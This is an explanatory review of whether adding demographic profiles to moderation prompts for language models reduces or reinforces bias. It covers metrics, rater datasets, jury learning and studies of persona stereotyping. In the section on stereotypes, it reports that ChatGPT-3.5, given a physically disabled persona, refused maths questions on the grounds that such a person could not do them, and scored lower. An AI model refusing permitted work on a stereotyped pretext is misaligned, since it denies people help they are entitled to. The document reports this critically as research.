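# Does demographic information in prompts reduce or reinforce bias in automated content moderation?

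## How demographic information enters a moderation prompt, and what bias means here

Content moderation means deciding which posts on an online platform break its rules and what to do about them. For years, the software that helped with this was a classifier, a program trained on posts people had already labelled, which could only score new posts for toxicity or hate. Large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, now do some of the same work. An operator instructs them in ordinary language through a text called the prompt. The operator can put almost anything in the prompt, including a demographic profile, which is a statement of someone's race, gender, age, religion, education, nationality or politics.

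Researchers disagree about how a profile affects the ratings. Some expect it to correct a model that already leans towards the views of some groups, while others expect it to trigger stereotypes. Still others expect little effect, because a person's race or age is a poor guide to how they will judge a particular post. Most of the experiments use small or mid-sized models and English text, so they are weaker evidence about the largest current systems or other languages.

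### How a model rates a post

In the simplest set-up, the operator pastes the platform's written policy into the prompt, adds the post, and asks whether the post breaks the policy. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes two versions, one with the policy alone and one that adds examples of posts that do and do not violate it. Operators like the method because they can change the rules by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges this advantage but concludes that the method is too unstable to use on its own, partly because users can word posts to evade it.

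*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for moderation at Meta. The prompt combines an instruction, a policy and the content. The model assigns a probability to the answer "violation", and the system flags the post if that probability reaches a threshold. Engineers use a separate batch of posts to set the threshold according to the mix of errors they will accept.

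At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the prompt ends where the answer should begin, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" can serve as a rating. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) uses the more probable answer as the label. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, instead offer five options, from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive), and keep all five probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. This gives them a distribution of ratings that they can compare with the distribution from a group of people.

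This gets harder with models that reason in writing before they answer. The written reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model gives it, and Liu and colleagues found that the probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. They got smoother scores by sampling several lines of reasoning for the same post and averaging the results.

### Where a profile can attach

A profile can describe the rater (the person judging the post), the post's author, or its target (the group it is about). The four prompts below ask about an invented post, "Another mosque on Mill Road. There goes the neighbourhood." Each is followed by the post and the options A to E.

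| Prompt | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| No profile | How offensive is this post? |
| Rater profile | You are a Muslim woman. How offensive is this post? |
| Author profile | A Muslim woman wrote this post. How offensive is it? |
| Vicarious prompt | How would Muslim women rate this post for offensiveness? |

The prompt with no profile is the baseline for the other three. The one with a rater profile is a persona prompt, because it asks the model to judge as a person who fits that description. Real prompts are about as simple as these. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) gives the model an identity, adds that it is "a data annotator", and asks it to identify hate speech. The paper also sorts personas by whether they belong to the group a post targets. For a post attacking Muslims, a Muslim persona is in-group and a Catholic persona is out-group.

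An author profile adds a fact about the post, while a rater profile only changes whose reading the model should produce. If a Muslim resident of Mill Road wrote the invented post, it could be a joke at the neighbours' expense, so a lower rating might be correct. The example prompt that Liu and colleagues print already has slots for author information, including the account's username, bio, stated country and follower count.

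Vicarious prompts ask a model how a given group would judge a text, a question researchers first put to people. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) collected people's predictions of what other political groups would find offensive. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) describes the resulting dataset of 2,338 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox and MSNBC. Raters judged comments themselves and guessed how people who do not share their politics would judge them. Persona and vicarious prompts for a model can differ by only a few words. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) tries both, using "If you are" a given identity for the persona form and "How does" that identity rate the sentence for the vicarious form.

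A moderation prompt needs a demographic profile of the target least often, because a model can usually tell from the post who the target is. A profile might help when the post uses coded language.

### Three kinds of bias

People who argue about bias in moderation often mean different things by it.

One error is over-flagging, which means marking harmless posts as harmful. It becomes a bias when it falls mainly on what one group writes, and posts in African American English are a well-known case. That group's harmless posts then disappear. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested hate speech detectors on machine-written text, including Perspective, a widely used scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Among posts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, so only about one flag in seven was right. In one of the wrongly flagged posts,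 the speaker cheerfully said they were glad to be gay.

Under-detection is the opposite error, in which a system misses harmful posts and the people they target bear the harm. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found both errors, in a balance that varied widely between services. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective flagged just 1.2% of the harmless posts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Google's Natural Language service missed 35.5% of the hateful posts but flagged 39.1% of the harmless ones. Among 400 posts about Jewish people in that dataset, half of them harmless, the Google service flagged 385.

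The remaining kind of bias concerns whose judgement the model reproduces. If its ratings are closer to White raters' than to Black raters', it favours one group's reading of the posts, even if none of its ratings is clearly wrong.

A change to the prompt can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, a hypothetical test set might contain 100 attacks on Muslims and 100 harmless posts by Muslim authors, and adding a profile might make the model flag more posts.

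| | No profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed, of 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Harmless posts flagged, of 100 | 10 | 25 |
| Verdicts that match most Muslim raters, of 200 | 146 | 157 |
| Verdicts that match most other raters, of 200 | 165 | 152 |

Whether the profile reduced bias depends on which measure one uses. The false negative rate, the share of harmful posts that the model misses, falls from 40% to 20%, while the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that it flags, rises from 10% to 25%. Total mistakes fall from 50 to 45, so a paper that reported only accuracy would show an improvement, even though Muslim authors lost two and a half times as many harmless posts as before. The model also used to match other raters better than Muslim raters, and now it matches Muslim raters slightly better.

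Several common measures squeeze such counts into one number, and each hides something. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of harmful posts that the model catches):

$$F_1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of harmful posts caught, $FP$ the number of harmless posts flagged, and $FN$ the number of harmful posts missed. In the example, F1 rises from 0.71 to 0.78, which hides the increase in harmless posts flagged. Many papers compute F1 separately for the harmful and harmless classes and average the two, a measure called macro-F1.

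Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels, after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected if the two sets were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. In the example, chance agreement is 50%, so when agreement with the true labels rises from 75% to 77.5%, kappa rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

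AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on the threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 but missed three quarters of the hateful posts, because it ranked posts fairly well but its threshold was poorly set. Hartmann and colleagues saw the same pattern often enough to suspect that threshold settings cause some of the errors.

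A profile might only raise every score. The model would then catch more attacks and flag more harmless posts, as in the invented table, but AUC would not change, and the operator could get the same result by lowering the threshold. The operator could not distinguish this from an improvement in the model's ability to tell attacks from harmless posts by looking at error rates alone.

### Why raters disagree

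All these error rates depend on each post having a correct answer, and people often disagree about what it is. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the research, sorts the causes of disagreement into three groups. The text may be ambiguous or lack context, the task may have vague instructions or an overly fine scale, and the raters differ in identity, values and care. The survey cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. No profile could predict that part of the disagreement.

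*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies, with participants in the United States, of how much ratings depend on who the rater is. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five used African American English, and five contained swearwords that did not refer to any group. The participants also completed questionnaires on seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, support for unrestricted speech, and traditionalism.

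Raters' ratings of the anti-Black posts varied somewhat with their race and gender, but much more with their beliefs. Black raters scored the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and White raters 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. Women rated the posts higher than men by a similar margin. Raters who were more conservative or scored higher on the racist beliefs scale found the posts less offensive, with correlations of −0.37 for conservatism and −0.51 for the scale. Black raters made up 13% of the sample, so the racial gap converts to a correlation of only about 0.1. Squaring the correlations shows that race accounts for roughly 1% of the variation between raters and the racist beliefs scale for about 26%.

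The results were different for posts in African American English and posts with swearing. White and Black raters did not detectably differ in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, although Sap and colleagues had expected them to. Raters who scored higher on racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call those posts racist (a correlation of 0.09). More traditional raters found swearing more offensive (0.25), and so did more conservative raters (0.17), even though conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did. A model that lowered its offensiveness ratings for every kind of post when given a conservative persona would therefore misrepresent how conservatives rate swearing.

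In the other study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six ratings per post. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but race, gender and politics no longer showed a clear association with those ratings. Conservatives did rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. The difference between the two studies is a reason to be cautious about the large correlations in the first, which used averages over five hand-picked posts. Averaging removes noise, which makes correlations look stronger than they would for the single posts a moderator judges.

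Sap and colleagues also ran a small pilot on Perspective. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racist beliefs scale, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference just misses conventional significance (p = 0.056), so it is weak evidence at most that software reproduces the attitudes of some raters.

### Datasets that record who the raters are

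To find out whether a profile moves a model's ratings towards a group's, researchers need reference ratings from real people whose demographics are on record. Four datasets of such ratings come up repeatedly. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, and *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) and *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) introduced the datasets of the same names.

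| Dataset | Material | Raters | Scale | Recorded about raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN, offensiveness part | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262, US | 1 to 5 | gender, age, race, education |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit | 11,143, US | ten items, combined into one score | gender, age and race, among others |
| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations | 104 after quality checks, US | safe, unsafe, unsure | gender, age group, race |
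| D3CODE | 4,554 English social media comments | 4,309, in 21 countries | 1 to 5 | region, gender, age, moral values |

POPQUORN has 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people, but most are for tasks other than rating offensiveness, such as rating politeness. Pei and Jurgens found that Black raters scored the same comment as more offensive than White raters did, by about 0.29 points, and found no detectable difference between men and women. Agreement among raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure related to kappa that allows for many raters) of 0.29.

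Each comment also has few minority raters, because it gets only about nine ratings and the sample mirrors the US population. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* lists White ratings for all 1,500 comments, but Black ratings for only 1,003 and Asian ratings for 708. For many comments, "the judgement of Black raters" must be the judgement of one or two people. Measuring Hate Speech and POPQUORN have a similar tilt, with White shares of 81% and 79%, according to *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024).

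Measuring Hate Speech has another peculiarity. Raters answered ten questions about each comment (is it insulting, does it dehumanise, does it call for violence, and so on), and Kennedy and colleagues combined the answers with a statistical model:

$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)}=\theta_n-(\delta_i+\alpha_j+\tau_k)$$

Here $P(k)$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives comment $n$ the answer $k$ on question $i$, so the left side is the log odds of that answer rather than the next lower one. The term $\theta_n$ is the hatefulness of the comment, $\delta_i$ the difficulty of the question, $\alpha_j$ the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching that answer. The comment's final score is $\theta_n$, which is adjusted for rater severity. This is sensible for a single scale of hatefulness, but if members of a group tend to be consistently stricter, the difference is included in $\alpha_j$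 and removed from the score. Finding out how a group judged a comment therefore requires the raw answers.

DICES-350 solves the problem of having too few ratings from each group, because every rater judged every conversation, and 23 of the 104 retained raters were Black and 25 White. However, the conversations involve people trying to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, so the results apply only loosely to social media posts. DICES-350 also includes labels from safety experts, which differed from the raters' majority label in 34% of conversations, nearly always because the expert judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe. An error rate can therefore differ considerably depending on which set of labels is used.

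D3CODE is the only one of the four with raters from many parts of the world, and at least three raters from each of eight regions rated every comment. Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mention social groups, which are also the comments that hate speech policies affect. Davani and colleagues warn against inferring policy from such data. If a group finds more posts offensive, it does not follow that platforms should apply different rules to that group.

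### Scoring a model against a group

An average rating can mislead when people disagree. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a sarcastic comment about abortion laws in the POPQUORN dataset, which four men and four women rated from A to E. Two men chose B and two chose C. Two women chose A, one chose C and one chose E. If the ratings are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, both groups average 0.375, even though the men nearly agree and the women's ratings span the whole scale.

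The alignment score compares whole distributions instead. It starts from the earth mover's distance (EMD): the amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other, times the number of rating steps it has to travel. For a model's distribution $p$ and a group's distribution $q$ on a $K$-point scale,

$$\mathrm{EMD}(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|\sum_{j\le k}p_j-\sum_{j\le k}q_j\right|,\qquad s=1-\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(p,q)}{K-1}.$$

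The score $s$ is 1 when the two distributions are identical. It is 0 in the worst case, where the model puts all its probability on A and everyone in the group chooses E, so all of that probability must move $K-1$ steps.

For the abortion comment, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and no profile put 52% on D and 40% on C. This gives $s$ = 0.76 when compared with the men's answers and 0.64 when compared with the women's. With a man's profile, the model's distribution moved down to centre on B, and the men's score rose to 0.91. With a woman's profile, the model put 84% on A, but the women's score rose only to 0.67 because half of the women had not chosen A. The conditioning effect, which is the change in a group's score when its profile is added to the prompt, is therefore about 0.15 for men and 0.04 for women.

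That is a single comment chosen as an illustration, and average effects over a dataset are much smaller. On a five-point scale, a change of 0.01 in $s$ corresponds to moving 4% of the probability by one step.

The score has a weakness that matters for groups with few raters. A model that spreads its probability widely will score better against a group whose ratings are also spread out, even if it has learned nothing about that group, and one or two raters on a comment cannot show much spread. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeat their comparisons with mode accuracy, a cruder metric that measures only whether the model's most likely option is also the group's most common answer.

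## The case that demographic information can reduce bias

Supporters of demographic profiles argue that an operator who names no group in the prompt is still choosing some group's reading of the post, without knowing which group's. Models learn to rate posts from text and labels that people wrote, and some groups supplied far more of these than others. Occhipinti and colleagues, for instance, found that when the prompt had no profile, models' ratings came closest to those of White, college-educated raters.

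### Who the majority outvotes

Many moderation datasets collect several ratings per post and keep only the majority's answer, which small groups rarely decide. If a group makes up 13% of the raters and each post gets five raters at random, members of the group form a majority on about 1.8% of posts. On the rest, their view becomes the label only if some raters outside the group share it. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) cites work by Prabhakaran and colleagues in which majority labels matched White raters' opinions better than Black raters', because few of the raters were Black. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) makes the same objection to majority voting. It describes a model that predicts each rater's answer separately before combining them, and that matched or beat ordinary models on seven subjective tasks.

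In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that 42.6% of all rater disagreement in the HateXplain dataset was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. A classifier they trained on majority labels was right about 80% of the time on posts where raters agreed and 58% of the time where they disagreed, and it was still fairly confident when it confused hateful and offensive posts. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a label that won by one vote is hard to predict. The results could also arise if raters drew the line differently for personal reasons, so they support the criticism of majority labels more than a remedy based on race or religion.

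*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, reports evidence that raters are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. Fleisig and colleagues argue for listening to members of the targeted group because they bear the harm and probably have the most relevant experience of it. A rater who knows a community's slang and history can recognise a coded insult, or a joke, that an outsider would misread. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which experts who knew the community's language made better-informed judgements than other raters. But they concede that only some disagreement arises because the dissenters know more.

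*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* applies this reasoning to models and hypothesizes that a model given an in-group persona will identify hate speech more accurately, but will also flag more harmless posts.

### Asking the model instead

Asking members of each group directly is expensive, while adding a line to a prompt costs almost nothing by comparison. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, call such recruitment "costly, slow, and sometimes impossible". In one dataset they use, at least 50 members of the targeted group rated each comment, so just 120 comments required at least 6,000 judgements.

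Amin and colleagues tested how well models can substitute for human raters. They used vicarious prompts, which asked models to estimate, for example, what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with women's actual ratings. A single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

That sounds more impressive than it is, because a handful of raters is a poor guide to a group. If a share $f$ of the group finds a comment toxic, the average of $k$ members' yes-or-no answers has an expected squared error of $f(1-f)/k$. The model's expected squared error is its bias squared plus the variance of its answers, so the model does better when

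$$\mu^2+V<\frac{f(1-f)}{k}.$$

With $f$ = 0.4 and four raters, the right side is 0.06, so a model that always gave the same answer could be wrong by 24 percentage points and still match the raters.

The comparison also doesn't show whether naming the group helped. If men and women mostly agree, a model could do well by judging how toxic a comment is to people in general. Amin and colleagues built a separate test for sensitivity to differences between groups, and human raters kept an advantage on it under some conditions. They also expect models to do worse on small or intersectional groups (people who share several characteristics, such as Black women), which are the hardest to recruit.

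### Jury learning

Before operators could describe a group to a chatbot, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, devised a way to choose whose judgement a classifier follows. Their system first learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would score a new comment. It works much like a film recommendation service, combining what it has learned about the comment, the rater and the groups the rater belongs to. They trained it on 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from a pool of 17,280 people, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

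The operator then fills twelve jury seats by description, for example with four Black women, four conservatives and four people of any background. The seats can depend on the topic, so that comments about women's rights get more women. The software draws real raters from the dataset who fit the seats, predicts each one's score and takes the average. It repeats the draw 100 times, because different people can fit the same description, and reports the median:

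$$V(x)=\operatorname*{median}_{b=1,\dots,100}\;\frac{1}{12}\sum_{j\in J_b}\hat y_j(x)$$

Here $J_b$ is one draw of twelve jurors and $\hat y_j(x)$ is juror $j$'s predicted score for comment $x$. In the tests, a comment counted as toxic if the verdict reached 1, "slightly toxic". If one kind of juror scores a comment 0.5 and another kind scores it 1.7, a jury with six of each averages 1.1 and calls the comment toxic, while a jury with ten of the first kind and two of the second averages 0.7 and does not call it toxic.

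On new comments, jury learning's predictions missed individual raters' scores by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everybody. The standard classifier did worst for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning cut to 0.65. But group membership alone accounted for only a little under a third of the overall improvement. When Gordon and colleagues removed the information about individuals and kept only their groups, the average error was 0.81, an improvement of 0.09 points out of the full 0.29.

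They also asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as a jury that mirrored the dataset, which was 74% White. They reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mainly on comments the raters had already disagreed about, so the choice of jurors matters in practice. Whether the new decisions were better depends on whether one accepts the moderators' choice of jurors.

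A persona prompt also lets the user choose who judges, but it leaves out most of jury learning's method. Jury learning predicts real people's judgments from ratings they gave, while a prompt supplies only a label and relies on whatever the model already associates with it. Gordon and colleagues deliberately avoided modelling a group as a single rater, because that commits the ecological fallacy of treating a group's average as if it described each member. Their interface also does not fill a jury seat when the dataset has too few matching raters. The test data had only 54 Hispanic conservative men, for example. A chatbot will usually answer as a Hispanic conservative man even if it has learned little about them.

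Fleisig and colleagues tested a method closer to prompting. Using the same dataset, they trained RoBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era, to predict each rater's score from the comment and a sentence describing the rater, such as "The reader is a 55-64 year old white female". Adding the description reduced the average error from 0.88 to 0.79. Adding a few survey answers about the rater's online habits and opinions instead reduced it by the same amount, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. So a demographic profile written as text can help a model predict ratings, at least if the model has been trained on many ratings from people with such profiles, which ordinary persona prompting doesn't involve.

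### Why ignoring group membership can preserve a disparity

A more general argument for demographic information comes from research on automated decisions about loans, jobs and university places. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed that a fair system should treat similar people similarly, where the task determines what counts as similar. In moderation, two equally harmless jokes should get the same verdict even if one uses a word that would be a slur from somebody else. A system may need to know who is speaking to recognise that the jokes are alike. According to *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), the early lesson of this work was that "fairness through unawareness", or deleting group membership from the data, does not help much because other features reveal it.

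Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, use a simulation of hiring to show what can go wrong when a classifier cannot see gender. Past hiring decisions in the simulation depended only on work experience, of which women had about 5 years on average and men about 11. They applied a method that uses gender in training but hides it from the finished classifier. It nearly equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair. Some short-haired women with twelve or more years of experience lost jobs they would previously have got, and some less experienced men with long hair gained them. Dialect could be a similar proxy in moderation. A system that was covertly more lenient toward African American English would not help Black authors who write standard English, and it would help anyone who imitated the dialect.

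They also show that, among all rules with equal false positive rates for two groups, the most accurate one flags a post when

$$P(Y=1\mid x,z)\ge s_z.$$

The left side is the probability that the post is harmful, given its features $x$ and the group $z$. The threshold $s_z$ depends on the group. This assumes that the operator knows the true probabilities, which nobody does.

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 200 posts by authors who use African American English and 200 by other authors, and half of each set is harmful. The model classifies some features of the dialect as aggression, so its scores for that group are too high.

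| Posts with a score of | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English, harmless | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| African American English, harmful | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| Other authors, harmless | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Other authors, harmful | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The operator can use one threshold for everybody or a higher one for posts in the dialect.

| | 0.5 for all | 0.7 for all | 0.7 for the dialect, 0.5 for others |
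|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts flagged, African American English | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless posts flagged, other authors | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmful posts missed, African American English | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful posts missed, other authors | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| All mistakes | 65 | 72 | 60 |

A single threshold of 0.5 removes three times as many harmless posts by authors who use the dialect as by other authors. Raising the threshold for everybody worsens the ratio to five to one and lets through many more attacks. The group-aware rule gives both groups the same error rates and makes the fewest mistakes overall. However, it lets through 15 more harmful posts by authors who use the dialect, some of which may attack other members of the same community.

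Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, also argue that hiding race from an algorithm can do harm. In their college admissions example, including race improved both equity and efficiency. But they add that a preference for fairness should change how an institution uses a prediction, for instance through its thresholds, not the prediction itself. This condition fits persona prompts awkwardly, because a persona prompt changes the prediction. A supporter could reply that the persona only specifies whose judgement the model should predict. That seems right, but the case for persona prompts then has to rest on the argument about majority labels. The hiring and admissions examples concern the person a decision affects, so they bear most directly on telling the model who wrote the post.

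Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) report in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that language models often fail to notice when a group matters. They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests reward a model for ignoring groups. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them equally. One asks whether a stereotype about poverty is more harmful when it is about Africans or about Europeans, or equally harmful for both. Their answer is Africans, which they acknowledge is a value judgement. They tested ten models in late 2024. The two that looked fairest on older tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones, where guessing would score 0.33.

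Instructions to be unbiased usually made models worse at recognising differences that matter. Instructions to pay attention to differences helped, but also led models to treat groups differently where they should not have. This is indirect evidence about moderation, because the models are now old and the questions do not cover reclaimed slurs. Still, it gives supporters of profiles reason to doubt that "be fair to everyone" is an adequate substitute, and to worry about over-correction.

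### What must be true for a profile to help

The argument succeeds only if the model leans somewhere without a profile, knows how the groups differ, and uses the profile to express that difference. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, split a person's judgement into parts that make these conditions easier to state:

$$y_{ij}=c(x_i)+\delta(x_i,z_j)+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

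The term $c(x_i)$ is how a broad pool of people would judge post $i$, and $\delta(x_i,z_j)$ is how far people with rater $j$'s profile tend to depart from that judgment. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is personal to rater $j$ and can't be predicted from any profile.

The model leans if its rating without a profile differs from $c+\delta$ for the group in question. If the two are equal, a profile has nothing to correct. Knowing how groups differ means having a reasonable estimate of $\delta$ for the particular post, because the shift can change direction between kinds of post. For Sap and colleagues' conservative raters, it changed direction between anti-Black posts and posts with swearing.

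A model could have this knowledge and still misuse the profile, by changing its ratings too much or on the wrong posts. Suppose a model with no profile matches White raters exactly, and Black raters score the same comments 0.29 points higher on average, the gap Pei and Jurgens found on a five-point scale. If a Black persona raises the model's average rating by 0.2 points, the gap shrinks to 0.09. If it raises the average by a full point, the model ends up 0.71 points too high, further from Black raters than it was with no profile.

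## The case that it reinforces bias, and the case that it changes little

Some critics expect overshooting. They think a profile makes the model draw on associations with a group, which come largely from stereotypes, rather than on how the group's members judge posts. Other critics argue that a person's race, age or gender predicts their ratings of posts so poorly that including it would improve almost nothing, even in a model with no stereotypes. People often raise the two objections together, but they imply different results.

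### Stereotypes in place of judgements

Relying on a stereotype could distort ratings by exaggerating a real difference between groups, creating a false one, or understating the variation within a group. The figures below are hypothetical and use a five-point scale from A to E.

| | Group's real ratings | Model's ratings with the group's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | 0.3 points above other raters | 0.8 points above |
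| Invention | Same as other raters | 0.4 points above |
| Flattening | 30% choose B, 40% C, 30% D | 100% choose C |

Flattening is easy to miss because the model's average can still be exactly right, as it is in the last row, where the alignment score would be only 0.85. Occhipinti and colleagues measured exaggeration in ratings under Black rater profiles, but much of the earlier evidence that personas trigger stereotypes came from other tasks.

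Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave 19 personas to four models and tested them on 24 datasets of exam-style questions, on subjects from physics to law. When asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, ChatGPT-3.5 answered no. When told to answer as a physically disabled person, it sometimes refused maths questions on the grounds that such a person couldn't do the calculations. It scored 33% lower on average with that persona than as an able-bodied person.

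Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors, and the rest were ordinary wrong answers. The wrong answers are more worrying for moderation, because nothing in them reveals the stereotype. ChatGPT-3.5 was 39% less accurate as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter on college maths questions that it attempted under both personas.

Gupta and colleagues report bias in 80% of personas for ChatGPT-3.5 and 42% for GPT-4-Turbo, the lowest rate among the four models. They counted a persona as biased if its accuracy fell significantly on at least one of 24 datasets, which could happen by chance. But ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy fell on at least 83% of the datasets for the disabled, religious and atheist personas, which chance can't explain. Telling the model not to make stereotypical assumptions had little effect, but adding relevant expertise to the persona, as in "a physically disabled historian",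 helped. The nearest equivalent in moderation might be "a Muslim woman who is a trained moderator", but that no longer describes an ordinary Muslim rater.

These results apply only partly to moderation. An exam question has the same correct answer for everyone, so any drop in accuracy is a fault, whereas a rating of a post may rightly depend on the rater. One of the three persona instructions was also to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which encourages the model to guess how clever the person is. All four models date from 2023.

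Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, studied caricature in longer text. They had GPT-4 write forum comments as people of different identities, 100 for each combination of identity and topic. When the topic was computers and electronics, the comments it wrote as "a person" were about computers, while those it wrote as "a nonbinary person" were about identity.

They define a caricature as text that one can tell apart from the default person's and that exaggerates what is distinctive about the persona. To measure exaggeration, they convert each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and find its position $a$ on a line running from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona. The score is

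$$E=\frac{a(p,t)-a(\varnothing,t)}{a(p,\varnothing)-a(\varnothing,t)}$$

Here $a(p,t)$ is the average position of comments by persona $p$ on topic $t$, $a(\varnothing,t)$ is the average for an unspecified person on that topic, and $a(p,\varnothing)$ is the average for the persona with no topic given. If these averages are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A score of 0 means the persona writes about the topic as an unspecified person would, and a score of 1 means it writes as if no topic had been given.

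The nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores on the forum task, and men and women had the lowest. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes, since some of the comments by "a woman" were about vacuum cleaners and housework. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so caricature may be less of a problem in moderation, where the model responds to a specific post.

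### Text about a group and text by it

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) traces the problem to training data. Most online text does not state its author's race or gender. When a text does name a group, an outsider may well have written it. The response to a prompt that names the group may therefore reflect what others write about its members more than what they write themselves.

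They tested this with 3,200 participants in the United States, 16 identities and four models from 2023. They compared the models' answers with group members' own answers and with outsiders' imitations of group members. On questions about politics and about what life is like for the group, the models' answers as a nonbinary person or a person with impaired vision were closer to the imitations than to group members' answers on most measures. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

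Using a name such as Darnell Pierre in the prompt often brought models' answers closer to those of real Black men than using the label "Black man" did. This fits the explanation, since text appears with its author's name far more often than with the author's race. The improvement was partial, and some models did not show it.

The same experiment also offers one of the best replies to the stereotype objection. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson asked participants of different races, and models given matching personas, to judge whether three posts were toxic. Neither real identity nor a persona changed the answers much, so the models showed no tendency to resemble outsiders. They conclude that personas probably do less harm in this kind of work than in the other uses they studied, and may be acceptable where human labels would cost too much. However, three posts are a very small sample, and they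 didn't include, for example, attacks on Muslims or gay people.

Flattening was more general, as the models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. A set of 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions on a question. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output made the text incoherent before the answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

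Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute the lack of variety in a persona's answers to a training objective that rewards the most likely text. That explanation is doubtful, because the objective rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, so a perfectly trained model would express minority opinions about as often as they appear in that data. For the GPT models, a better explanation may be later training to make them agreeable, which the three researchers also mention. Whatever the cause, a persona that nearly always gives the same answer can't represent a group whose members disagree.

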